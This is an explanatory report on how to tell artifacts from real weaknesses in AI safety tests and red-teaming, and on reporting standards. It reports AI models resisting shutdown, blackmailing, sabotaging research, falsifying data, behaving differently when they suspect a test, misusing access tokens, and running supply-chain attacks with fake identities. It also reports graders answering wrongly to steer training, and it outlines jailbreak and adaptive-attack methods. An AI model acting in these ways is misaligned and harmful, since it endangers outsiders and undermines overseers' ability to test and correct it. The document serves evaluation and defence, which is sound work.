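The test counted even looking at a file before complying as a failure, so the first row doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93 per cent of runs. The clearest instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, which made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

Google DeepMind's researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions were a simpler explanation than a drive to survive. The fourth row is their best evidence, because a model with a strong drive to survive should have resisted most when it faced permanent replacement. They don't rule out a weak preference for survival, and they don't claim that their wording would work everywhere. Even 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent.

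A reader of the original post got a similar result with a different method. The reader suspected that the models were behaving as they had in training, where an automatic grader rewards finished tasks, so they rewrote the prompt to award points for allowing the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0 of 100 runs for o3 and 1 of 100 for codex-mini. When a warning much like "never run again" was added, no model resisted in more than 2 of 100 runs. The reader had tuned the wording on codex-mini and o4-mini, so the result for o3 is more convincing than the results for those two models.

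The two teams disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggest. Google DeepMind's researchers tried Palisade's clearer prompts in their own set-up and found them less effective than the prompts they had written themselves. Palisade later replied that Google DeepMind's wording hadn't eliminated resistance in every model either. But it agreed that the models were mostly trying to finish the task, and said it had never blamed a drive to survive. Palisade's *Help keep AI under human control*, from December 2025, attributes the resistance to current training, which seems to produce models that "go hard" at tasks and are therefore harder to interrupt. In February 2026 Palisade demonstrated shutdown resistance on a robot. In simulated trials, explicit instructions to allow shutdown again reduced resistance without eliminating it.

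People still disagree about what the behaviour means for future systems. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal, so more capable models will find many more such harmful shortcuts than developers can forbid one by one. Another replied that the goal of finishing the current task explained all the data, and no longer considered the case evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation. The second commenter is right about these experiments, but the experiments don't test the first commenter's prediction about more capable models.

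Neither team measured how often real developers write instructions as ambiguous as the original ones. If many do, clarifying the prompt removes the behaviour from the test but not from those developers' products. Google DeepMind's researchers acknowledge this danger and call it "accident risk", meaning harm that neither the user nor the model intended.

### When a model suspects a test

Another problem with staged scenarios is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually look for it in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. Anthropic repeated the blackmail scenario with an added instruction telling the model to consider whether the situation was a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation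 was a test.

If suspicion caused that difference, a contrived setting can hide bad behaviour. For example, if Claude suspected a test half the time, the overall rate would be about 31 per cent, well below the 55 per cent expected if it always believed the situation was real. But the comparison doesn't prove that suspicion was the cause, because the runs were grouped by Claude's own reasoning and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

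Suspicion can also provoke bad behaviour, because a model that thinks it is solving a puzzle may break rules that it would follow at work. In Google DeepMind's shutdown experiment, Gemini questioned whether the notice was part of the real challenge in 33 per cent of the runs in which it failed to comply, and in 89 per cent when the instructions had warned it about the notice. OpenAI notes that a model may act carelessly because it wrongly believes it is in a toy environment. In the research-sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected a test more often than any other model. It secretly interfered in 7 of the 12 runs in which it voiced this suspicion and in 4 of the other 8, but those numbers are too small to show an effect.

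Because the effect can go either way, testers can't correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had this problem when it tested GPT-6 Astra. In one staged task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Across Apollo's tests, however, Astra's reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high reasoning setting and in 50.6 per cent at the highest. Apollo, which had only three days for the work, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra being aligned.

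Discarding runs in which a model mentions a test only partly solves the problem, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from runs with no such mention, but say that this is far from enough to rule out subtler awareness.

### Replaying real work

Another approach is to start from tasks people have given a model in real use. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. For each task, it kept the earlier conversation unchanged and had Astra and Sol each produce a new final turn, using the same software and system prompt as the real product. The models couldn't access the original systems, so another AI model supplied the results of their actions, sometimes by running code in a reconstructed copy of the files.

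To check how realistic the replays were, OpenAI showed Sol the original and the replayed versions and asked it to pick out the real one. Sol chose Astra's replay as the real one 42.6 per cent of the time; 50 per cent would mean it couldn't tell them apart. A monitor then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

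| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks flagged at level 3 (none reached level 4) | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks flagged at level 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Tasks in which the reasoning showed awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

The serious cases were less dramatic than blackmail. In one, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra found a secret access token in a running service's settings and used it to read workplace messages without asking permission. At Astra's rate of about one serious flag in 1,600 tasks, a typical set of 20 runs would have about a 1 per cent chance of containing at least one. A hand-written scenario can reveal a rare behaviour by creating the conditions for it, but measuring how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary work requires a large sample of that work.

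Evaluation awareness was higher in the replay than in the original traffic, where the rate was only 0.76 per cent. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still had 57 per cent fewer level 3 flags than Sol. The monitor is a more serious concern because it relied on the models' reasoning to judge misbehaviour. OpenAI reports elsewhere in the same document that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating information in its reasoning. The monitor may therefore have missed some of Astra's misbehaviour, which could explain part of the improvement.

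The method also has a limited range. OpenAI's staff use Codex differently from its customers, and OpenAI treats the results mainly as evidence about its internal use. The models produced only the last turn of each conversation, so the test would miss a problem that builds up over several turns. People may also start giving a more capable model tasks that nobody gave the old one.

Tests based on real conversations don't necessarily give a realistic error rate. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks are based on conversations that its existing models had handled badly, and OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The Codex tasks are a better basis for estimating a rate because OpenAI didn't select them for difficulty.

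### Attacks on outsiders during cyber tests

In July 2026, AI agents attacked real people and organisations during a test. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute tested seven models on two simulated networks, in 122 runs. It gave them internet access so that they could download tools, and had the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

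The most serious was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people use. Mythos 5 submitted such code to a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

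The test itself contributed to the behaviour. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it seem impossible to solve within the rules. Nobody had specifically told the agents not to use the internet in this way. But the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

AISI then built a simulation, described in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), to find out whether GPT-6 Astra would do the same. Other AI models simulated everything outside Astra, so it couldn't reach any real system. AISI gave Astra a difficult hacking challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The cyber classifiers were again off.

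Astra carried out a full supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs and Sol in 6.3 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). GPT-5.5 never did so in a smaller set of tests. Astra typically wrote malicious code for an outside project and submitted it under fake identities, sometimes after making harmless contributions to build trust.

AISI also took the ten scenarios most likely to produce an attack and told Astra more plainly that anything not listed was out of bounds. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Early results in OpenAI's system card show a similar drop, from 60 of 499 samples (12 per cent) when the instructions didn't mention internet access to 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. That 12 per cent is much lower than the later rate of 29.2 per cent, probably because the scenarios or the scoring had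 changed, so neither number is a fixed property of Astra.

The simulation's automated replies may have raised the rate. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, but the only reply it got was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as a yes, even after noting that no human had written it. A human supervisor could have said no, so the rate may overstate the risk in supervised work. It is more relevant to agents that run unattended, for example overnight.

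### How far can an incident vouch for a simulation?

The July incident involved a real maintainer and a real project, so it answers the objection that models attack outsiders only when the outsiders are imaginary. But AISI can't be certain when the agent understood that they were real. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. AISI says the results would be much weaker evidence about the real world if Astra attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation.

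A model can still harm a real target while believing it is fake, though. AISI notes that in earlier incidents, models from other developers acted out of bounds after wrongly stating that parts of their surroundings were simulated. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar error in one of Irregular's tests. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them some. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into that website, believing it was part of the exercise.

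The incident is much weaker support for the simulated rates. Astra wasn't involved in it, and Mythos 5, which was responsible for most of it, isn't among the three models with published rates. Sol is the only model that was involved in the incident and has a published rate. According to OpenAI, Sol misused an access token and made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet, but it didn't try to plant code in anybody's project. Sol had 35 runs in July. If its real attack rate matched the simulated rate of 6.3 per cent, there would be about a one in ten chance of seeing no supply-chain attacks in 35 runs, so the two results neither confirm nor contradict each other.

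The July runs also weren't independent. One agent left public messages, accounts and files that later agents found and used, so dividing 10 by 122 doesn't give a reliable rate for a fresh run. AISI also modelled the simulation on such incidents, so some resemblance was inevitable.

The simulation helps explain the July incident, but the incident is weaker evidence about the simulation's rates. AISI had suggested that missing instructions about internet use contributed to the incident, but it couldn't test that by studying the incident alone. In the simulation, it could change the instructions and rerun the scenario. Attacks dropped sharply, which makes the explanation more plausible, at least for Astra.

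Both the incident and the simulation involved hacking challenges with the classifiers off. They give testers good reason to restrict internet access and state the limits of a task. AISI and OpenAI have started to address both measures. But they are poor evidence of how Astra behaves when a customer asks it to fix a website with the normal safeguards on. AISI says it has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

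### From a scenario to a rate

Staged tests are most informative when researchers change one condition and keep the rest the same. Lynch and colleagues did this with models that grade other models' work. The graders read conversations in which an AI model had refused an instruction for ethical reasons, and had to say whether that model had followed the instruction. The correct answer was always "no". When told that conversations marked "no" would be used to train future models not to behave that way, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong answer in 74.4 per cent of 90 attempts. When told this about conversations marked "yes", it was wrong in 3.3 per cent.

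Only the stated use of the answers had changed, so that change must have caused most of the difference. This is strong evidence that a grader's view of the consequences can affect its answers. But the 74.4 per cent comes from 18 conversations about AI welfare and surveillance, chosen because Claude models tend to care about those subjects. A company that uses Claude to grade customer-service calls shouldn't expect an error rate that high.

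To estimate how often a staged behaviour would occur in real use, testers also need to know how often the situation arises. Suppose the pharmacy chain stages a conversation in which a customer's insulin prescription has expired and the doctor's office is closed, and the assistant extends the prescription without authorisation in 12 of 20 runs. The chain handles two million conversations a year, but it can't estimate how many would lead to an unauthorised extension without knowing how many involve this situation.

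| How often the situation arises | Such conversations per year | Expected unauthorised extensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 conversation in 100,000 | 20 | 12 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 120 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,200 |

The staged test provides only the 60 per cent figure, and with 20 runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 78 per cent. The difference between the rows matters far more, and the chain can learn which row applies only by searching its records of real conversations. It should also check whether real customers describe the problem as clearly as the script did, because the assistant may behave differently when they don't.

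Before the assistant launches, the chain has no such records and can only guess how often the situation will arise. It can still act on the staged result by having the reordering tool reject expired prescriptions, which is worth doing even if the situation is rare.

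## How can an artifact be told from a real weakness?

Google DeepMind tested its explanation of shutdown resistance by changing the instructions and rerunning the experiment. Red teams can test any disputed result the same way, by changing the tested configuration until it matches the one the claim is about and seeing whether the attack still works.

Telling an artifact from a real weakness involves two easily confused questions. Internal validity concerns whether the missing filter, rather than something else, caused the result. External validity, as defined in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), concerns how far a finding generalises to other settings. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that neither establishes the other. For example, a red team may show that a filter stops an attack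 in the laboratory without learning whether it would do so on a live website.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar mistake, which it calls the "internal-validity trap". Automated attackers find more weaknesses than human red-teamers on several benchmarks, but that isn't enough to conclude, as some people do, that automation can replace the humans. Every benchmark fixes in advance which harms and types of attack it covers, so the results can't show whether humans or automated attackers would find the weaknesses it leaves out.

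The pharmacy chain's red team has to answer both questions. It has a jailbreak that gets the bare model to help forge prescriptions, and it wants to know whether customers could use the jailbreak on the website.

### List the differences

The team starts by listing everything that differs between its test and the website, including the model version, system prompt, filter, temperature, tools and account limits. The list should include differences that make the test harder as well as those that make it easier.

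Differences in the testing software are easy to miss. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI replayed real ChatGPT conversations to forecast a new model's misbehaviour. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.4 would use the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web ("calculator hacking") at a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2.

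To find the cause of the forecast errors, researchers ran GPT-5.4's own conversations through the testing software. The model and users were the same as in real use, so any remaining gap had to come from the software. The software accounted for most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Any developer with a live product can run the same check. A large gap means the list of differences between testing and real use is missing something. The list alone can't show which differences matter.

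### Restore the missing parts, alone and together

Suppose the pharmacy's list comes down to two missing parts, the system prompt and the filter. The team makes 200 attempts with each combination.

| | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt off | 120 successes (60%) | 90 successes (45%) |
| System prompt on | 110 successes (55%) | 3 successes (1.5%) |

A team that restored only one part at a time would have concluded that neither does much. The system prompt alone lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points, which could be chance, and the filter alone lowers it by 15. If each part removed the same proportion of successes whether or not the other was present, the full system's success rate would be

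60% × (55/60) × (45/60) ≈ 41%

The actual rate is 1.5 per cent because the effect of one part depends on the other. The team finds out why by reading the answers. The jailbreak makes the model write in a disguised form that the filter often can't read. The system prompt tells the model to use plain English, which rarely stops it from giving a harmful answer but does let the filter recognise one.

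The 60 per cent rate reflects a real weakness in the bare model, but it is an artifact if somebody presents it as the website's rate. The chain has also learned that its filter depends on a line in the system prompt. If an employee deletes that line to make the assistant sound friendlier, the success rate could return to 45 per cent.

Safeguards can also work less well together than their separate results suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, attacked six safeguards around the small model Vicuna 7B, one at a time. On average, 47 per cent of the harmful requests succeeded against every one of the six. When they attacked all six working together, 57 per cent succeeded. After they added a seventh safeguard, the full set refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, including 23 that no safeguard refused on its own.

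A cause can stay hidden until testers remove stronger ones. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. The company's files revealed that its main client used the product to watch ethnic minorities in Myanmar, and the model added a warning to the email in 65 per cent of runs. Moving the scenario to Sweden lowered this only to 59 per cent. But once the researchers removed several stronger reasons to warn the investors, the same change lowered the rate from 19 to 3 per cent.

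The number of attempts needed to test every combination grows quickly. Ten missing parts have 1,024 combinations, which at 200 attempts each comes to more than 200,000. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) used a standard shortcut for four components, running 8 of the 16 combinations, chosen so that the effect of a single component would not be confused with the effect of any pair. The effects of different pairs can still be confused with one another, so the shortcut is best for finding which parts to test fully. It would probably have picked out the pharmacy's system prompt, which lowers the success rate by about 24 points when averaged over both filter settings.

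If the team can run only one more test, it should restore everything at once. That test shows whether the jailbreak works on the website, and testing the other combinations helps explain the result. The team should also send the requests without the jailbreak to see how much it adds. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, three of the five large systems gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreak attempts than to plain requests.

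The same method can show that a system seemed secure only because of how it was configured for the test. Windows NT received its security rating on machines with disabled floppy drives, and re-enabling the drive was enough to let an intruder read protected files.

### How much do three successes prove?

The three successes prove that the jailbreak can work on the full system only if someone has read the answers and confirmed them. A judge that wrongly counts 4 per cent of failures as successes would report about eight successes in 200 attempts even if the jailbreak never worked.

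The true success rate is less certain. The usual textbook formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.2 to 3.2 per cent, which includes impossible negative rates. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends other methods for small samples, including the Wilson interval:

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* · √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate (0.015), *n* is the number of attempts (200), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The interval is about 0.5 to 4.3 per cent. The more cautious exact (Clopper–Pearson) method gives 0.3 to 4.3 per cent.

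An attacker who can keep trying has an even chance of success within about 16 tries if each try has a 4.3 per cent chance of working. At 0.5 per cent, they need about 140 tries, and the chain may have closed their account by then.

If the team had made only 50 attempts on the full system, it might have seen no successes at all. At a true rate of 1.5 per cent, this would happen almost half the time (0.985⁵⁰ ≈ 47%). Some common methods would then give an interval from zero to zero, as *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out. The upper end of the exact interval after *n* failures is

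1 − 0.025^(1/*n*)

An attack that fails in all 50 attempts could still have a true success rate of about 7.1 per cent.

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent. If the team tried 20 requests ten times each, some requests were probably easier than others, and the 200 attempts contain less information than they seem to. Kaur gives a rough correction, which is to divide the number of attempts by

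1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of tries per request and *ρ* measures how alike the results for one request are. With ten tries and a *ρ* of 0.1, the 200 attempts are worth about 105. Kaur also counts an expert who sends 100 messages, adjusting each in response to the last, as having run one trial. To get a second, the team would have to start again from scratch, for example with another expert who knew nothing of what the first had learned.

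The interval also applies only to the kinds of requests in the test. Kaur shows that a clean result on test prompts puts no limit on the rate for real prompts unless something connects the two. Prompts in two popular benchmarks were over three times as similar to one another as to ordinary users' messages. The benchmark prompts might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

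### Remove the suspicious feature

Some tests contain a feature that real use lacks, such as an odd line in the instructions. Testers can remove that feature and keep everything else the same. If the behaviour found in the test disappears, the feature was necessary for it in that test, but other causes may still produce the same behaviour elsewhere.

A dispute about AI models that resist shutdown shows the difference. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers found that self-preserving sabotage almost disappeared when prompts didn't stress the importance of the model's goals. They noted that businesses almost never include such emphasis in their prompts, which made the behaviour look like an artifact. But Song, whose team studied whether models protect other models from shutdown, said the team's prompts contained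 no such language, and Gemini 3 Flash still disabled a shutdown mechanism to protect another model. Song's result doesn't overturn the DeepMind finding, because the teams studied different behaviours, but it shows that this general kind of sabotage doesn't always require that wording.

A change meant to remove one feature can also add another. Aditya and Gerson gave a model a number-guessing game in which it could cheat by reading a file. When they stopped presenting the game as a test, cheating fell by 20 points. But when they read the model's reasoning from before and after the change, they saw that it had also started to treat the game as a hacking puzzle, where looking for such files is normal. That probably encouraged cheating, so the test framing may have increased cheating by more than 20 points.

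Even moving an instruction can change how a model behaves. In over 100,000 trials on 13 models, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* found that models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt than in the user's message. A tester who rewrites an instruction and moves it at the same time can't tell which change made the difference.

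*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises research on AI scheming for often lacking hypotheses and control conditions, much like research on ape language in the 1960s and 1970s. Aditya and Gerson included a control in their email experiment by replacing the surveillance material with dull content. The warnings fell from 65 per cent to zero, so the model wasn't simply adding them to every email.

Looking inside the model can't yet replace such experiments. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than agents that only read the transcript. Motives are even harder to establish, because nobody can check a model's true reason for an action. *Model Incrimination* therefore looks for several independent experiments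 that point to the same explanation.

### Vary the strength and report the whole curve

A single setting can be misleading, so testers should vary the number of tries, the amount of computation and the strength of the safeguards, and report every result. The first attack on KataGo had largely stopped working long before KataGo was using a normal amount of search, but the second still won most games at ten million visits. A success rate that falls steeply towards zero suggests an artifact, while a slow decline suggests a real weakness that the defence only makes harder to exploit.

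Settings can also interact. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the effect of temperature depended on the number of tries, so a curve based on single tries can fail to show an effect that appears over many tries.

Measured success rates are poor evidence of what would happen with more tries than were tested. Some researchers have assumed that success rises with the number of tries along a simple curve called a power law, and have used a hundred tries to predict the result of a thousand. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that success rates don't follow a clean power law. It also argues that an apparent change in the curve at large numbers of tries may have come from the limited size of the datasets. If the pharmacy is worried about an attacker who tries 1,000 times, its red team should make 1,000 tries.

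### Let the attacker adapt

When a restored safeguard stops one attack, the team can't conclude that it would stop others. One filter that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested blocks unnatural-looking text. It caught every prompt that ended in an odd string of characters, but none of the 100 prompts written in fluent sentences.

A different attack method can succeed more often, even with a smaller budget. Against the best safeguard in the same study, 3 per cent of requests succeeded when a search program built the prompts, and 19 per cent succeeded when an AI model rewrote its own prompts. The second method used one-thirtieth of the search budget.

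Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. When they adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12. Against two prompt-injection defences, a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, while an adapted search succeeded over 95 per cent of the time.

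Those results are a strong reason to distrust a defence that has been tested only against old attacks. They are weaker evidence about ordinary criminals, because Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much that would cost. The pharmacy's red team should use a large budget before claiming that the filter is sound, but keep to a few evenings and a hundred dollars when estimating what the expected attacker could do.

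The team should therefore build a new attack against the whole website, starting from the three attempts that worked. If the new attack fails, either the website is secure or the attack is bad. To help tell which, Kaur recommends first trying the method on a model known to have the weakness. If the method fails there too, its failure against the website is little evidence that the website is secure.

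### Try other systems and ask who could use the attack

An attack that works on systems it wasn't built for is unlikely to depend on a quirk of the original test. A Go player's wins against JBXKata005 were convincing partly because the researchers didn't control that bot's settings.

An attack's failure on other systems is harder to interpret. The stop-sign attack failed in nearly all the tests on commercial cars, but it still exposed a real weakness in at least one of them. Repeating a result on a second system also takes as many runs as the original did. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated part of their study on Llama 2, the first two runs seemed to confirm what they had found on Vicuna, but after a third run the results no longer supported it.

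An attack can pass all these tests and still pose no threat. If the pharmacy's jailbreak needed permission to edit the system prompt, the hatchway rule might exclude it, since someone with that permission could just tell the assistant to help. A forger who can copy a real prescription at home may also never bother with the chatbot. Technical tests can't show whether forgers would use it, but the chain's fraud records might.

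Some results can't yet be classified as artifacts or real weaknesses because nobody has repeated the test with the missing part of the deployment restored. In the Zero Energy test, for example, no security team responded to alerts. That alone doesn't make the break-ins an artifact, but we can't assume they would succeed against a company with such a team. To find out, AISI would have to add the defenders and run the test again.

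### When the deployed configuration is secret, changing or in the future

Outsiders often can't see a product's system prompt or filters, so they can't restore them one at a time. They can still attack the product through an ordinary account, with every hidden part in place. This can show that an attack works, but not which part let it through. They can also test the model with a range of plausible prompts and filters, and claim only what holds for all of them.

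Estimating rates is harder, because outsiders don't have the company's records of real use. Williams and colleagues replaced OpenAI's private conversations with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Forecasts from the public data were right about which of two models would do better 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That is accurate enough to show roughly which problems are common, but not for a close comparison.

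Test results can go out of date quickly when a product changes every week. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next, and updates to the system prompt may explain part of this. The pharmacy could repeat its 200 attempts on the full system after every update, and rerun the other combinations only if the rate changed. It would notice a return to 45 per cent, but could easily miss a rise from 1.5 to 3 per cent.

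If the product doesn't exist yet, testers can make a forecast and check it later. Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 before seeing the real figures. Across several releases, they correctly predicted the direction of 84 per cent of the changes in which a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that the rates would stay the same as the previous model's.

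Forecasts of this kind also miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a one in ten chance of appearing in a sample of one million. After studying cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic said its pre-release checks had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has since added tests that target the same behaviour, including a faulty hacking challenge with no permitted solution. These tests should help catch a repeat but may not reveal a new kind of failure.

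The pharmacy chain can test its planned assistant with a draft system prompt and the filter it intends to buy. The result would apply only if the chain launches that same configuration, so it should repeat the full-system test on the finished website before customers can use it.

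## What should a red-team report say about configuration?

The pharmacy chain's red team has two success rates for the same jailbreak, 60 per cent on the bare model and 1.5 per cent on the full website. Both are accurate, but readers who see only one, without its configuration, can't tell what it is evidence for. Since 2025, governments have published a good deal of guidance on reporting AI tests, but much of it is written for developers and some of it doesn't cover red-teaming.

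### The UK's principles and example safety case

In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the AI Security Institute advises developers to describe their safeguards before testing them. The process has five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, lists the ones it plans to deploy, documents evidence that they work, plans regular retests, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. In the first step, the developer should also name "the threat actors being considered and any assumptions being made".

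The list of safeguards should include controls on who gets access, such as identity checks, and measures that keep the other safeguards working over time, as well as the refusals and filters that red teams usually attack. Readers can then compare the list with the test. For example, if the pharmacy lists a filter and an account limit, but its red team used accounts that were exempt from the limit, they can see that the limit wasn't tested. AISI offers a template of questions to go with the principles, but it can't make anyone use it.

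*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, which AISI staff wrote with outside researchers, applies these steps to an imaginary developer. The developer must argue that the safeguards in its test are a "conservative proxy" for the deployed ones, so that any error makes the product look less safe than it is. Account bans complicate the test because red-teamers who keep losing their accounts have less time to look for jailbreaks. Instead of banning them, the developer tells them whenever they would have been banned and adds a time penalty to their score. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account, which sets the size of the penalty.

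Suppose one of the pharmacy's red-teamers needs ten hours to get five useful answers and would have lost four accounts along the way. If replacing an account takes three hours, the attack would take 22 hours in total. The report should give both figures, because the ten hours alone would understate the website's protection, and the 22 alone wouldn't show how much of that protection depends on the sign-up checks.

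The imaginary test differs from deployment in one other way. The deployed product gets a fix for known jailbreaks every 24 hours, while in the test the fix comes after 24 hours or three successful harmful requests, whichever is sooner. This seems to make the tested safeguards stronger than the real ones. The paper justifies the difference with experts' judgement that a novice couldn't use more than three answers a day, so a real attacker would gain no more between fixes than the red team did. If that assumption is wrong and an attacker could use fifty answers in a day, they would do better against the product than the red team did in the test. But the paper states both the difference and the assumption, so a critic can see what to challenge.

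### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary way to show compliance, and the Commission has confirmed that the Code is adequate for this. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

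The Code is voluntary, but developers have reason to follow it. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that from 2 August 2026 its AI Office can demand information, request access to a model, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its global annual turnover. The office prefers to start with technical discussions. The Commission says it will focus on whether companies that have signed the Code follow it.

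The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that covers model tests. Tests must be reproducible and have internal and external validity. A developer can show external validity by documenting the test environment and "the ways in which it diverges from the real-world context". This is close to saying that a report should list the differences between test and deployment, but the Code gives it as an example of good evidence, not a fixed requirement.

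The Code supports both sides of the dispute over realistic testing. Testers must be as skilled at drawing out a model's abilities as the attackers they are worried about, and must "match the expected use context", for example by giving the model the same tools. Where appropriate, they should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They must also test the safeguards under attack, more thoroughly the more the developer's safety case relies on them.

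Developers then send the AI Office a report on each model. It must include the system prompt, the differences between versions of the model, the resources available to testers, and at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place against the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. Developers may have to update the report if the model gets new tools, more computation or a new use, or if anything seriously undermines the external validity of earlier tests.

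Most of this stays between the developer and the regulator. The public gets a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risk. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. A pharmacy chain isn't one of them and has no right to read its supplier's full report.

Practice may fall short of the Code even where it applies. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests, and outside evaluators should also get adequate time, but Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra.

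### Drafts from NIST, and advice from Canada

NIST's guidance is voluntary, and much of it is still in draft. In January 2026, NIST announced a draft called AI 800-2 on its page *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers automated benchmarks, which are only a small part of red-teaming. NIST is also preparing a broader standard on AI testing, which it says was still an outline in July.

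Another draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), defines a model as its architecture and parameters, which excludes any filter that checks the model's answers. A developer could therefore meet the drafted standard without mentioning what a red team most needs to know about, the safeguards that determine whether a jailbreak works on the pharmacy's website. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that too little has been published on documenting whole systems to support a standard, and they asked readers whether to widen the definition.

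When NIST was drafting guidance on misuse, CDT (2024), a digital rights group in Washington, asked it to encourage developers to red-team in "realistic deployment environments". CDT also pointed out that a developer's guardrails may not carry over to products that other companies build, and wanted developers to tell those companies how uncertain their test results were.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the UK, the US and the EU. Its *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that tests reflect real conditions of use as far as is practical, but it puts red-teaming outside its scope. It also advises evaluators who keep adjusting their prompts to record every change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. This advice would suit red teams too, because their records would show how many attacks failed before they found one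 that worked.

The closest thing to a general reporting standard is a blog post from Canada's industry department (ISED). In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, ISED asks evaluators to explain why they ran a test, what they measured, which version and settings they used, how uncertain the result is, and what interest they have in it. Evaluators should also make clear whether the result describes a single attempt or a user rephrasing the same request hundreds of times. The post covers jailbreak tests and is useful to both outside testers and developers. It has no legal force, and ISED doesn't ask testers to restore missing safeguards and run the test again.

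### Who decides whether a finding counts?

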